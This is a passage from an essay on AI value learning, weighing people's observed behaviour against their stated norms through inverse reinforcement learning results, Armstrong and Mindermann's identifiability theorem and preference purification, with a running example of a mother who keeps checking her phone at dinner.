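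Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, proposed calling the preferences people want to have "goals" and those they would rather not have "urges". Shingles can cause a severe itch, but a sufferer would not scratch if somebody threatened to shoot him for it. Because the threat would stop him, by Caplan's test the disease has merely given him a preference for scratching, yet nobody would conclude that he is getting what he wants when he scratches himself raw.

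To show how urges can override other preferences, Alexander gave each preference a numerical strength and assumed that people act on the strongest. He imagined a version of Caplan whose wish to stay sober and look after his family has a strength of 100 and whose urge to drink has a strength of 200. Medication, AA meetings, therapy, a threat from his boss, a $20,000 stake and a book on self-control raise the wish to 190 and lower the urge to 180, so he stays sober. Then a friend dies and he drops out of AA. The wish falls to 170, the urge returns to 200, and he drinks again. A learner that relied on his conduct would infer that he started caring about his family and then stopped, although he cared about them throughout.

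The example shows why the gun test is so uninformative about values, although Alexander doesn't claim that human brains literally work this way. Fear of death can outweigh almost anything, so a change in someone's behaviour under threat doesn't show whether he endorsed the original behaviour.

In a later essay, *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander also attacked the line between preferences and constraints. Someone holding her breath feels at each moment that she could last one more second, yet no reward would get her to three minutes, and there is no obvious point at which "won't" becomes "can't". He added that Caplan's theory risks becoming unfalsifiable, because if a psychotic man keeps attacking the police while they threaten to shoot him, a determined defender of the theory could say that he preferred to be shot. That charge is a little unfair,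 because by Caplan's own test a man who ignores a gun probably has a constraint.

Under Alexander's distinction, if a gay man in a traditional religious community wishes he were straight, his attraction to men is an urge and conforming is his goal. Alexander acknowledges that this is awkward, and Caplan had raised a similar difficulty, betting that most gay teenagers would take a pill to change. An assistant that always sided with goals would help the man suppress his feelings, even though they seem the better guide here. Like Huck, he may endorse the norm simply because other people taught it to him.

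### Sen's two apples

Even when a person acts deliberately and regrets nothing, her choice may not show what she would like. In 1977 the economist Amartya Sen told a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. When the second boy asks which he would have taken, the first says the small one, of course. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since that is the apple he got.

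The polite boy would have chosen an apple that he didn't want. Sen used the word "commitment" for choosing an option when you believe another available option would leave you better off. He contrasted it with sympathy, in which someone else's suffering makes you feel worse, so helping them brings you some relief.

Suppose Maya visits a bad-tempered uncle every Sunday because she thinks she owes it to him. A learner that trusts behaviour may conclude that she enjoys the visits and suggest a second one on Wednesdays. A defender of revealed preference can widen "preference" to include duty, which makes it true by definition that she prefers to go. But then we can't infer from her preferences what she would enjoy or what would make her life better.

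Choices depend on beliefs as well. Schwarz discusses someone who may take a banana because she suspects that the apple beside it is wax. If a real apple is worth 10 to her, the banana 6 and a wax apple nothing, she will take the banana if she thinks the apple is more than 40 percent likely to be wax. An observer who didn't know about her suspicion would wrongly conclude that she prefers bananas to apples.

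### What would she do if things were different?

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor has suggested a refinement of revealed preference that deals with some of these problems. She argues that a claim about what someone really values should predict what that person would do both in their present situation and in substantially different ones, such as if they had different information or expected other people to behave differently.

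The claim that Maya prefers to have her phone at dinner fits the record well. It also implies that she would still pick it up if everyone else's phone were in the drawer, and if she knew about her eighteen lapses. If she wouldn't, the claim describes how she responds to one kind of evening and is wrong as a general account of her values. The TikTok experiment shows how large this error can be, since many students who wanted to be paid before they would leave by themselves would have paid for everyone to leave together.

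Taylor's refinement lets a learner use what people say without taking it on trust. If Maya says she would happily put her phone away if the others did, her assistant can check that prediction. If the norm she professes would not change her behaviour in any situation, the learner can reasonably treat it as empty.

It is still unclear which situations should count. A $1,000 payment would also change Maya's conduct, but that wouldn't show that she values phone-free dinners. The learner needs a reason to treat what she does when well informed as more revealing than what she does for a large bribe, and it can't get that reason just by observing more of her choices.

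### Where costs keep people honest

The weakest premise in the economists' argument is that a person's choices reflect her values more accurately when she has to bear the consequences. This can only be true if she gives those consequences their full weight when she chooses. In the earlier example of present bias, Maya gave her later regret only half its weight when she was at the table, yet that regret was the consequence that should have made her choice reflect her values.

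The claim that talk has no consequences for the speaker also needs qualifying, because a person who instructs an obedient assistant is affected by what it then does. It is hard to dispute, though, that people give something up when they make a choice.

Having to live with the consequences is a much better check on everyday choices whose results come quickly and fall mainly on the chooser. An app picking the next song for Stafford's classical enthusiast should probably play more Taylor Swift. He knows what the songs sound like, he can skip any of them, and nobody else has to listen. The same goes for someone's usual lunch order or route home.

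Behaviour is also the natural evidence when a learner needs only a forecast. A supermarket ordering eggs needs to know how many cartons of each kind people will buy, and their reasons hardly matter. *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* (2024) argues that preferences inferred from behaviour can also explain it well when several states of mind would produce the same behaviour, or when the environment is a significant part of the cause.

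Behaviour can also expose insincere factual claims. In *You Don't Believe You!*, Caplan considers a meat-eater who says that vegan food is always tastier, cheaper and healthier. Her eating meat is strong evidence that she doesn't believe it. But if she says that everyone is morally obliged to be vegan, he thinks her eating meat mostly shows a lack of integrity, which is common, and is little evidence about whether she is right. She may believe in the obligation but care more about eating what she likes.

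Caplan makes an exception for people with a long record of following demanding principles. When someone like that breaks one of her stated principles, we can fairly doubt that she believes it. If Maya has kept every other difficult promise to her family and ignores only the one about phones, her assistant has some reason to wonder whether she means it.

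## The case for trusting stated norms and treating behaviour as error

Someone who takes Maya at her word would tell her assistant to hold the notifications and treat the eighteen pickups as mistakes. On this view, what she says after thinking about her evenings is a better guide to her values than what she does at the table, which temptation and habit distort. People sometimes summarise this as "behaviour is noise", but that can mean two very different things.

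A kitchen scale can be wrong because its reading fluctuates or because somebody left a bowl on it. The cook can reduce the first error by weighing the flour twenty times and taking the average. The bowl makes all twenty readings too high, and she will find that out only by checking them against something else.

Maya's conduct might likewise contain random error: she usually does what she prefers and sometimes slips. A learner can then estimate her preferences from her conduct alone. Her conduct might instead contain systematic error, which pushes her the same way almost every night. We can call that an error only by some standard other than her conduct, and the obvious candidate is what she endorses on reflection. Most value learners allow only for random error, but defending Maya's norm requires assuming systematic error.

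### Why random error can't save Maya's norm

In the Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β*R*), and a smaller β means more mistakes. Dividing one of Maya's two probabilities by the other gives

*P*(phone) / *P*(no phone) = exp(β[*R*(phone) − *R*(no phone)]).

Her ratio is 9, so the difference in reward is ln 9 / β, or about 2.2/β, in favour of the phone.

Assuming that Maya makes more mistakes, which means lowering β, moves this answer further from her norm. The difference is 2.2 if β is 1 and 22 if β is 0.1, because someone that erratic must want her phone very badly to pick it up nine times out of ten. In general, if she picks it up a fraction *p* of the time, the difference is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/β. This is positive for every positive β whenever *p* is more than a half, so the more frequent choice always gets the higher reward.

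If Maya preferred, even slightly, to leave the phone alone, her chance of picking it up at each dinner would be below 50 percent under the model. The probability of eighteen or more pickups in twenty dinners would then be at most about 0.02 percent.

A Boltzmann learner can tolerate many departures from the Boltzmann formula, though. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that the learner correctly infers what would be best for a person if, in every situation, she takes the best action more often than any other and takes each of the rest at least occasionally. If Maya valued phone-free dinners and managed twelve out of twenty, the learner would get her preference right, whatever caused the other eight pickups. But if she values them and manages only two, it infers the opposite preference.

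### Inferring the bias along with the preference

A designer can deal with systematic error by building it into the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

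In their test case, a person walks through a small grid of streets to find lunch. The model multiplies the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*), so nearby rewards are especially tempting, much as in present bias. Alice doesn't foresee this temptation. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and gives in. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

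The learner considers many possible people, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs about which shops are open, their value of *k*, their foresight and their rate of random error. It calculates how likely each person would be to take the observed route, then multiplies that by how plausible that person was to begin with. This gives a probability for every combination of taste and bias.

In one test, a person ate at the donut shop on two trips out of three, but the learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. On the other trip she had taken Beth's detour, which is much easier to explain if she was avoiding temptation than if she simply liked donuts. A model that didn't account for the bias inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the detour as random error.

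Evans and colleagues also showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54 percent thought she preferred the café, though the margin of error included an even split. At best, the agreement shows that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, and people may be wrong about strangers. When other participants had to explain Alice's and Beth's routes without knowing what the walkers believed, they favoured false beliefs and simple preference over temptation as explanations.

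Maya might have her own version of the detour. Suppose her assistant starts with even odds between two explanations: either she likes having her phone at dinner, or she wants it gone and gives in. Both predict the eighteen pickups equally well, so those evenings leave the odds unchanged. The assistant then learns that on one of the other two evenings she locked the phone in the car before sitting down. If she would do that 2 percent of the time if she likes having the phone and 30 percent of the time if she wants it gone, that one evening raises the probability that she wants it gone to about 94 percent.

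This depends on a decision by the designers. Evans and colleagues count a person's undiscounted rewards as her preferences and her discounting as a bias. A theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann implies that they could not have derived this choice from observed behaviour alone.

### People who are still finding out what they like

A person may also choose badly because she is still learning what she prefers, as when a viewer tries every genre before settling on thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can infer from watching such a person.

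Suppose an observer knows only that a person's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can do almost as well for her as she does for herself by assuming that her latest choice is the best one. But the observer can't always learn how strongly she prefers it. Someone who watches a thriller every night may enjoy nothing else, or may enjoy everything equally.

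If she is Boltzmann-rational and her estimates of her own rewards become accurate over time, the observer can also learn how much she likes each of the less favoured genres from how often she picks it. The observer's average error shrinks as the record of her choices grows.

If phone-free dinners are new to Maya, her assistant has good reason to give her early lapses less weight. That reason doesn't apply if she has been lapsing for years. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that people's choices, or their estimates of what they enjoy, improve with experience, so a learner built on their results would eventually infer that Maya wants the phone. They also acknowledge that the Boltzmann model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning.

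### When the learner's model of people is wrong

In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found that a learner did far worse when it wrongly assumed people were Boltzmann-rational than when it knew how they were irrational. In one example, a short-sighted walker can see at most four steps ahead and heads for the only reward in view. A learner that assumes she also considered a more distant reward concludes that the distant one can't be much better.

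A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan, in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), describe a shopper who has no way to judge a cheaper package on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this will wrongly infer that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes her choice for the worst one available and updates strongly towards the opposite of what she wants.

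Researchers disagree about how much small errors in a learner's model of human behaviour matter. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that such errors can lead to large errors in the inferred values when actions vary continuously, as when someone presses a pedal. For any record of behaviour, one can describe a person who acts almost exactly as the learner assumes, and whose most likely actions were the recorded ones, but whose values the learner gets badly wrong. Such a person is very contrived, because she departs from the model only at the exact actions in the record.

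Hong and colleagues therefore put more weight on a reassuring result. If behaviour meets a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of human behaviour. Roughly, this means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla.

They tested this with ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the pad's position improved as the researchers changed its model of the players from near-perfect play to the way these people played. That is encouraging, but the learner had to estimate only one number, and presumably none of the players had mixed feelings about landing.

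Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to Hong and colleagues' use of the numerical distance between reward functions to measure error. Suppose one function gives 0.001 for leaving the phone and −0.001 for taking it, and another swaps the two numbers. The functions are very close numerically but rank the two acts in opposite order. When Skalse and Abate compared functions by how they rank possible courses of action, they found that even a tiny mistake about how much a person discounts the future can produce an inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one.

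For example, suppose someone can borrow 1,000 points today by giving up 1,010.1 tomorrow. If she multiplies tomorrow's points by 0.99, the loan is worth nothing to her and doesn't affect what she does. If she multiplies them by 0.98, it is worth about 10 points, and a loan a hundred times larger is worth about 1,000. A person's true reward function could contain enormous loans that cancel out at her own discount rate, and so don't affect her behaviour, but would outweigh everything else at a slightly different rate.

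These worst cases don't show that such errors are common, and Skalse and Abate point out that ruling out some reward functions in advance might prevent them. A wrong value of β doesn't affect the ranking. But estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so it is easy to get discounting wrong.

This makes it risky to rely on a record of Maya's conduct and a rough model of how people behave, though it doesn't show that her words are right. Skalse and Abate suggest combining behaviour with other kinds of data, and one obvious kind is what people say about their own mistakes.

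### Why a considered judgement might be better evidence

The positive argument for trusting a person's considered view is that she forms it under better conditions than those in which she acts. In the 1970s, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to choosing well. He thought social policy should aim to satisfy people's true preferences, except for malice, envy and other hostile preferences, however well informed.

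Maya comes closer to meeting Harsanyi's conditions for a true preference at breakfast than at ten past seven with a message flashing. But even the norm she states at breakfast may not be her true preference, since she might drop it if she learned that her children talk more when someone looks up a football result at the table.

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) give a more practical test in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*. They distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests, and name five factors that make the two more likely to differ:

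- passive choice, where something happens unless the person acts
- complexity
- limited personal experience
- marketing by third parties
- choices whose costs and benefits come at different times

Maya's phone use does badly on this test. Her notifications arrive unless she turns them off, only two of her twenty dinners were phone-free, so she has little to compare the rest with, companies work hard to bring her back to their apps, and her regret comes after the pleasure. Only complexity seems not to apply. Stafford's classical enthusiast, who chose Taylor Swift again after 847 hours, does much better.

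Beshears and colleagues recommend using reported preferences together with five other approaches, not simply replacing people's choices with their words. The other approaches are to estimate a model that includes people's biases, make people choose actively, look at the choices they make after long experience, combine the choices of many people, and find out what people choose when they are well informed. In passages quoted in Healthcare Economist's *revealed preferences* (2008), they argue that early choices are likely to be further from a person's interests than experienced ones, and that self-reports should have "some standing".

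Combining many people's choices helps only with random errors. If one person picks the wrong pension fund by accident and another makes the opposite mistake, the average may be sensible. But if nearly everybody puts off saving, averaging their choices won't remove the error.

People can also state preferences about choices they have never faced. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, remarks that he has never had the chance to show through his behaviour that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He argues that a learner can infer this from other things he values, such as his health. Similarly, someone who doesn't want the flu and believes that a vaccine helps prevent it will want the vaccine.

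Maya's reasons for her norm are therefore worth knowing. If she wants phones off the table because she thinks they stop her son talking, her assistant can infer that she would also object to a television in the dining room, and what would change her mind. De Font-Reaulx ends with the example of someone who values smoking only because he falsely believes it hardly affects his health, and leaves open whether an AI should help him get what he wants or what he would want if he knew the truth.

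### Extrapolated volition

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on people's extrapolated volition, meaning roughly what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. In his example, a diamond is in one of two boxes, and someone asks for box A because she wrongly thinks the diamond is there. Her decision is to take box A, but her volition is to have box B. The system would extrapolate the volition of humanity as a whole and act only where people's extrapolated wishes sufficiently agreed.

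He also recognised that extrapolation can take people far from their present views. The woman with the boxes would agree at once if somebody told her where the diamond was, but a wish that Maya would form only after centuries of further thought might seem bizarre to her today. An assistant that acted on that wish would hardly be taking Maya at her word.

Extrapolation also departs from the stated norm in cases where it should. Huckleberry Finn would probably stop believing that he ought to turn Jim in if he were better educated. But extrapolation also appeals to who people wish they were, which can bring bad norms back in, as it might for the gay man whose community has taught him to wish he were straight. Yudkowsky could answer that the man would lose this wish if he knew more and thought for longer. That may well be true, but nobody can run the extrapolation to check.

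### Is there a rational Maya inside?

All these proposals assume that removing a person's mistakes leaves something definite behind. Economists call the attempt to remove them preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach implicitly treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. If the shell distorts what the agent wants, economists can try to reconstruct the original wishes. But psychology gives little reason to think that such an agent exists.

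A diner might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. She may know everything relevant about both, reason perfectly well, and still find whichever is in front more appealing. In that case, the display may not be causing a mistake, and there may be no answer to which she really prefers. Similarly, Maya might want a long conversation when she is rested and a quiet half-hour with her phone when she is worn out, without being wrong on either evening.

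*The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purifying preferences does not require an inner agent. The paper distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how well someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. A purified preference can therefore be one that would make her attitudes coherent, even if no inner agent already holds it.

This is a good reply to the charge of inventing a little person in Maya's head, but it doesn't obviously favour her norm. She could make her attitudes coherent by losing interest in her phone, or by deciding that phones at dinner are fine. Something else has to determine which attitude should change, and people who trust stated norms have usually assumed that it should be the one behind the behaviour.

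### Stated norms are biased reports too

Stated norms can also contain systematic error. If Maya tells her friends a stricter rule than she believes in, her assistant could average what she says on fifty occasions and still overestimate how strict her beliefs are, because averaging removes slips of the tongue but not the influence of her audience.

Privacy would help with that, but a calm moment can distort her judgement too. At breakfast Maya isn't tired and has no message waiting, so she may underrate how much she will want half an hour to herself that evening. Her evening self can also seem like another person, which makes it easy to set a rule for her. And she may be repeating what her parents told her about table manners without having asked herself whether she agrees.

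A value learner has to examine the conditions behind a person's words as carefully as those behind her choices. The case for trusting her words is strongest when she has spoken privately, about her own life, knowing the relevant facts, and when her conduct does badly on the test from Beshears and colleagues.

Suppose an employee has told only her assistant that she should be saving for retirement, but has contributed nothing for six years. Her employer does not enrol staff automatically, and the form asks her to choose among forty funds. She has never experienced retirement, and saving would mean giving up money now for a benefit decades away. Because these obstacles could explain her failure to contribute, it is very weak evidence that she would rather be poor at seventy. Her assistant could fill in the form, explain in two sentences what it would cost her each month, and ask her to sign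 or decline. If she read it and declined, the assistant would learn much more from that choice than from the previous six years.

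## Why observed behaviour cannot decide between the two

If one designer trusts Maya's conduct and another trusts the norm she professes, recording more of her dinners would not settle their disagreement, even if they kept recording for the rest of her life.

Let *v* be how much more Maya values a phone-free dinner than one with her phone, and let *b* be the phone's pull on her apart from what she values. Under the Boltzmann model with β set to 1, we can infer only *v* − *b* from her dinners, and it is about −2.2. The designer who trusts her norm can claim that *v* is 1 and *b* is 3.2, meaning she values phone-free dinners but the phone's pull is stronger. The designer who trusts her conduct can claim that *v* is −2.2 and *b* is 0, meaning she simply prefers her phone. Both claims predict about eighteen pickups in twenty dinners, or 1,800 in 2,000, so observing more dinners would not decide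 between them.

A third designer could propose that *v* is −5 and *b* is −2.8. In that case Maya hates phone-free dinners and would pick up her phone even more often if not for a guilty habit she doesn't endorse. Observing more dinners would make the estimate of −2.2 more precise, but it wouldn't determine how to divide that number between *v* and *b*.

### Any values fit any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the problem is much more general. It defines a policy as a description of what someone would do in every situation, and a planner as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. To explain Maya's policy π, a learner has to find a planner *p* and a reward function *R* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

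They assume that the learner already knows π perfectly. This is a generous assumption, because π covers even the hypothetical situations that Taylor's refinement of revealed preference asks about. Yet any reward function still fits any policy under some planner, and the proof is short:

1. Take Maya's policy, π.
2. Choose any reward function *R*, however ridiculous. Suppose it rewards her for eating cold soup and for nothing else.
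3. Define a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.
4. Apply this planner to *R*. It returns π, so the pair fits everything Maya does, including heating her soup.

No step depends on what *R* is, so the same argument works for any values we attribute to her. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

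Economists have a related problem. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, choices alone don't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and patience, even if she chooses sensibly given her beliefs. One way round this is to assume the rewards are known. For example, if an analyst assumes that a serving player wants only to win the game, the player's choices become evidence about her beliefs. Maya's assistant can't do this, because it is trying to learn her rewards.

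### Three absurd accounts of Maya

The planner in the proof is silly because it describes someone whose values don't affect what she does. A designer could ban it, but Armstrong and Mindermann also describe absurd accounts in which the planner responds to the reward function. Here are three pairs of planner and reward function that fit Maya's policy perfectly.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Maya |
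|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns her policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She values nothing and acts as she does anyway |
| Greedy: takes the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does, every time |
| Anti-greedy: takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do anything else, and fails every time |

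The greedy pair is the extreme case of trusting behaviour. It implies that Maya never makes mistakes, so she wanted her phone on eighteen evenings and wanted to leave it alone on two. An assistant that accepted this would never help her change anything. The anti-greedy pair treats all her behaviour as error, so an assistant that accepted it would try to stop her from doing whatever she was doing, such as feeding her children.

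The sign reversal behind the anti-greedy pair also works on sensible accounts. Any pair that fits the behaviour will still fit if every reward's sign is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given, because the two changes cancel out. If Maya's conduct fits a mother who loves her children and is fairly good at caring for them, it also fits a mother who wants to harm them but whose attempts help them instead.

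### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. It seems that a learner should do the same and reject the theory that the mother is murderous. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures something's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

If an account fits Maya, one short instruction that runs its planner on its reward function produces her policy. No account that fits her can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for her policy. The three absurd accounts are almost as short as an account can be, because each needs little more than that program. The greedy one, for example, adds a line that gives 1 point for following the policy and a line that picks the act with the most points.

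This argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which such operations take only a few symbols. Someone could invent a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the sensible account of Maya, but they would have to know that account already.

So the sensible account can't be much shorter than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is actually longer, mainly because it has to contain a lot of information about mistakes. In anchoring experiments, for example, people offered more or less for goods after thinking about an irrelevant number, the last digits of their social security number. A sensible account has to specify how strong this bias is in each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, all of which the absurd accounts leave out.

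That step is the weakest in the argument. If Maya's brain produces her behaviour from something like values and biases, the shortest program for her policy might work in the same way. The sensible account would then add almost nothing to the program's length. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple recipe for separating values from mistakes, but they accept that this isn't proof.

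Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed account remains. A program might contain a list of numbers and an instruction to choose the option with the lowest one. It describes a sensible person avoiding what she dislikes if the numbers are costs, or someone who always does what she likes least if they are rewards. Both descriptions use the same program, so they are equally long.

Counting a program's running time doesn't make simplicity a workable criterion either. The indifferent planner doesn't use the reward function, so it runs about as fast as Maya's policy by itself.

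### How badly could an assistant go wrong?

Regret here means how far an outcome falls short of the best one available, measured by the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever an assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible.

Suppose the wrong choice about Maya's notifications would leave her 10 units worse off than the right one. An assistant that always holds them has a regret of 10 if she wants them. One that flips a coin has an average regret of 5 whether or not she wants them, and no other strategy guarantees less.

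The best course of action under a reward function *R* is the worst under −*R*. Whatever the assistant does, its regret under *R* and its regret under −*R* add up to the difference in reward between the best and worst courses of action, so at least one of the two regrets is half that difference or more.

The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a typical assistant would perform this poorly. It also holds only if every reward function within fixed limits is still possible, so it doesn't apply to an assistant with any good reason to reject the interpretation that the mother is murderous.

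### Experimenting on Maya, or asking her

Perhaps the designers have been too passive and should have the assistant run experiments. Work on a narrower problem suggests that this sometimes helps. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, but may misperceive them.

Suppose a diner gets a good meal half the time at a certain restaurant but remembers one bad meal in five as good, so she thinks 60 percent of her meals there are good. An unbiased diner whose meals there are good 60 percent of the time would arrive at the same estimate. If their estimates match in this way for every restaurant they try, an observer who sees only where the two diners eat can't tell them apart, however long it watches.

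Biechy and colleagues then let the observer interfere by making one option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, but a user with strong enough confirmation bias keeps choosing it because she explains away results that contradict her beliefs. The test can miss other biases. For example, someone who overlooks some good meals but never mistakes a bad one for good will react to a run of bad meals just as an unbiased person would.

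The experiment works when two users would behave differently in some situation that the observer can create. Armstrong and Mindermann's rival accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no experiment can show which is right.

Asking Maya does not settle the question, because her answer is also behaviour. When she says that dinners should be phone-free, that statement is already part of her policy. The indifferent planner returns it along with the rest of her behaviour, and on the greedy account it shows only that she wanted to say it.

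The same problem appears in the numbers. Suppose Maya rates phone-free dinners at 1, on the same scale as *v*. Let *s* be the amount by which her rating exceeds her real valuation, perhaps because she wants her mother-in-law's approval, so that *v* + *s* = 1. The assistant now has two equations but three unknowns, *v*, *b* and *s*. If *s* is 0, then *v* is 1 and *b* is 3.2, and she is akratic. If *s* is 3.2, then *v* is −2.2 and *b* is 0, and her norm is only for show.

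If the assistant assumes that people's assertions about their values are usually accurate, it can set *s* close to 0 and work out the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption. It distinguishes between accounts that fit the same behaviour, and nobody can derive it from observation alone. Economists who set *b* to 0 on the grounds that people choose what they prefer are also making a normative assumption, so neither choice rests on evidence alone.

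Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* discusses a narrower assumption, that people's statements of regret are accurate. If Maya says "I knew I shouldn't have looked", the assistant would count that look as a mistake. This seems reasonable for a spoiled dinner, but Huckleberry Finn regretted protecting Jim, and the assistant would be badly wrong to count that as a mistake.

### Looking inside

An assistant might also try to find out how a person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice holding a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob. She might want his money, or she might want to seduce him by letting him win. She calls his bet, which makes sense if she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, but also if she wants to seduce him and his confidence has convinced her that she will probably lose.

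If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code and see which calculation she had made. But they would have to be confident that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really stood for that. It is much harder to know what a pattern of activity in a human brain stands for.

The rule for finding values could still be fairly short. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a procedure that searches an agent's code for one part that scores possible histories and another that uses those scores to choose actions. The procedure can be a few lines long even if the scoring part is enormous. It would find nothing in a human brain, and a rule for humans would need many more assumptions about how people work.

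### Learning what lying looks like

In *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong proposes training an AI system to recognise when people are lying about facts, then using it to judge which of their claims about their values to trust. People who claim values they don't have often hesitate or grimace, much as they do when they lie about where they were last night. He thinks this happens because each of us has a model of our own values, which makes them feel like facts to us. The method's normative assumption is that lying about values resembles lying about facts.

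One advantage of this plan is that designers can check the training examples. Armstrong objects elsewhere that having people label which statements about values are lies is just asking humans again, and the labellers may themselves be biased or dishonest. When the lies are about facts, designers can often check them against a receipt or a recording.

Sincere people can be wrong about themselves. One commenter on the post has seen people claim values they obviously lacked, and says that most of them truly believed they were kind or loved animals and didn't notice their own behaviour. A perfect lie detector would pass anyone who was sincere in this way. It would catch Maya if she knowingly pretended to care about phones in front of her mother-in-law, but not if she had deceived herself. It would also pass Huck when he says he ought to turn Jim in. In the equations above, the detector removes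 only the part of *s* that Maya knows about.

Another comment on the post argues that "I value animals" is much less informative than "I value animals more than economic growth". Maya may be truthful when she says she values phone-free dinners and still value half an hour to herself more. An assistant using Armstrong's method would do better to ask her which of the two she values more.

### Do people already agree about each other?

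People work out what their friends want every day, and their friends often confirm it, but they rely on assumptions as well as behaviour to do so. Armstrong considers this apparent counterexample in *Is my result wrong*. He argues that humans share much the same mental equipment for interpreting one another, which supplies these assumptions. Two observers therefore usually reach similar conclusions about what someone wants, and that person usually agrees.

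Armstrong accepts that in familiar situations it makes sense to rely on our own judgement of what people want. Programmers who build a clickbait detector, for example, use their own judgement to pick out headlines that people will click on but wouldn't really want to read. He expects such judgements to fail in unfamiliar situations, and to vary somewhat between people and cultures.

One commenter objects more strongly that the same reasoning would prove that computers don't have files. A physicist could predict everything a computer does without mentioning files, and would need an extra rule to find them, but nobody concludes that files are imaginary. The commenter suggests a rough rule for finding values, which is that what a person does serves her values better than most of the alternatives would have.

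This is a good reply to the absurd accounts, because someone who wanted to harm her children would have many better ways to do it than packing their lunches. But both designers could accept this reply and continue to disagree about Maya, since a person can satisfy the rule across her whole life and still go wrong at dinner.

People also seem to agree least when a person's norm and conduct conflict over something moral. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) discusses two stories about a man named Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and acts on it. In the other, loosely based on Huckleberry Finn, he believes in discrimination but sometimes feels a pull towards equality and acts on that. In both, he wishes the pull would go away. People tended to say that the first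 Jim didn't value discrimination but the second did value equality. People are also less likely to see weakness of will when they approve of the desire that wins.

Most people favour equality, so they may well agree about both Jims. But they disagree when their morals differ. Newman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment about a man whose considered belief about homosexuality conflicted with his feelings. Liberals tended to see the belief as part of his true self if it was accepting but not if it was condemning, and conservatives did the reverse.

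In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman repeated two related experiments, but not that one, with 803 Americans. In one, participants were more likely to think a change in someone's character reflected that person's true self when the change matched the participants' own politics. Partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the variation in answers an effect accounts for, was 0.35, compared with 0.04 in the original study.

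Maya's designers can probably rely on ordinary judgement, because few people have strong moral views about phones at dinner. Relying on it is much riskier in the case of the gay man in a traditional religious community who wishes he were straight. A liberal designer would be inclined to count his attraction to men as part of what he values, and a conservative designer to count it as something he is fighting, even if both had a complete record of everything he had said and done.

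## Modelling words and deeds together with a theory of the gap

Designers must make some normative assumption, but they can write it down, work out what it implies about Maya, and look for cases where it fails. A theory of the gap explains how one set of values produces both a person's words and conduct that contradicts them. With such a theory, a learner can use both Maya's praise of phone-free dinners and her eighteen pickups as evidence about the same values, without taking either at face value.

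### Adding a private choice

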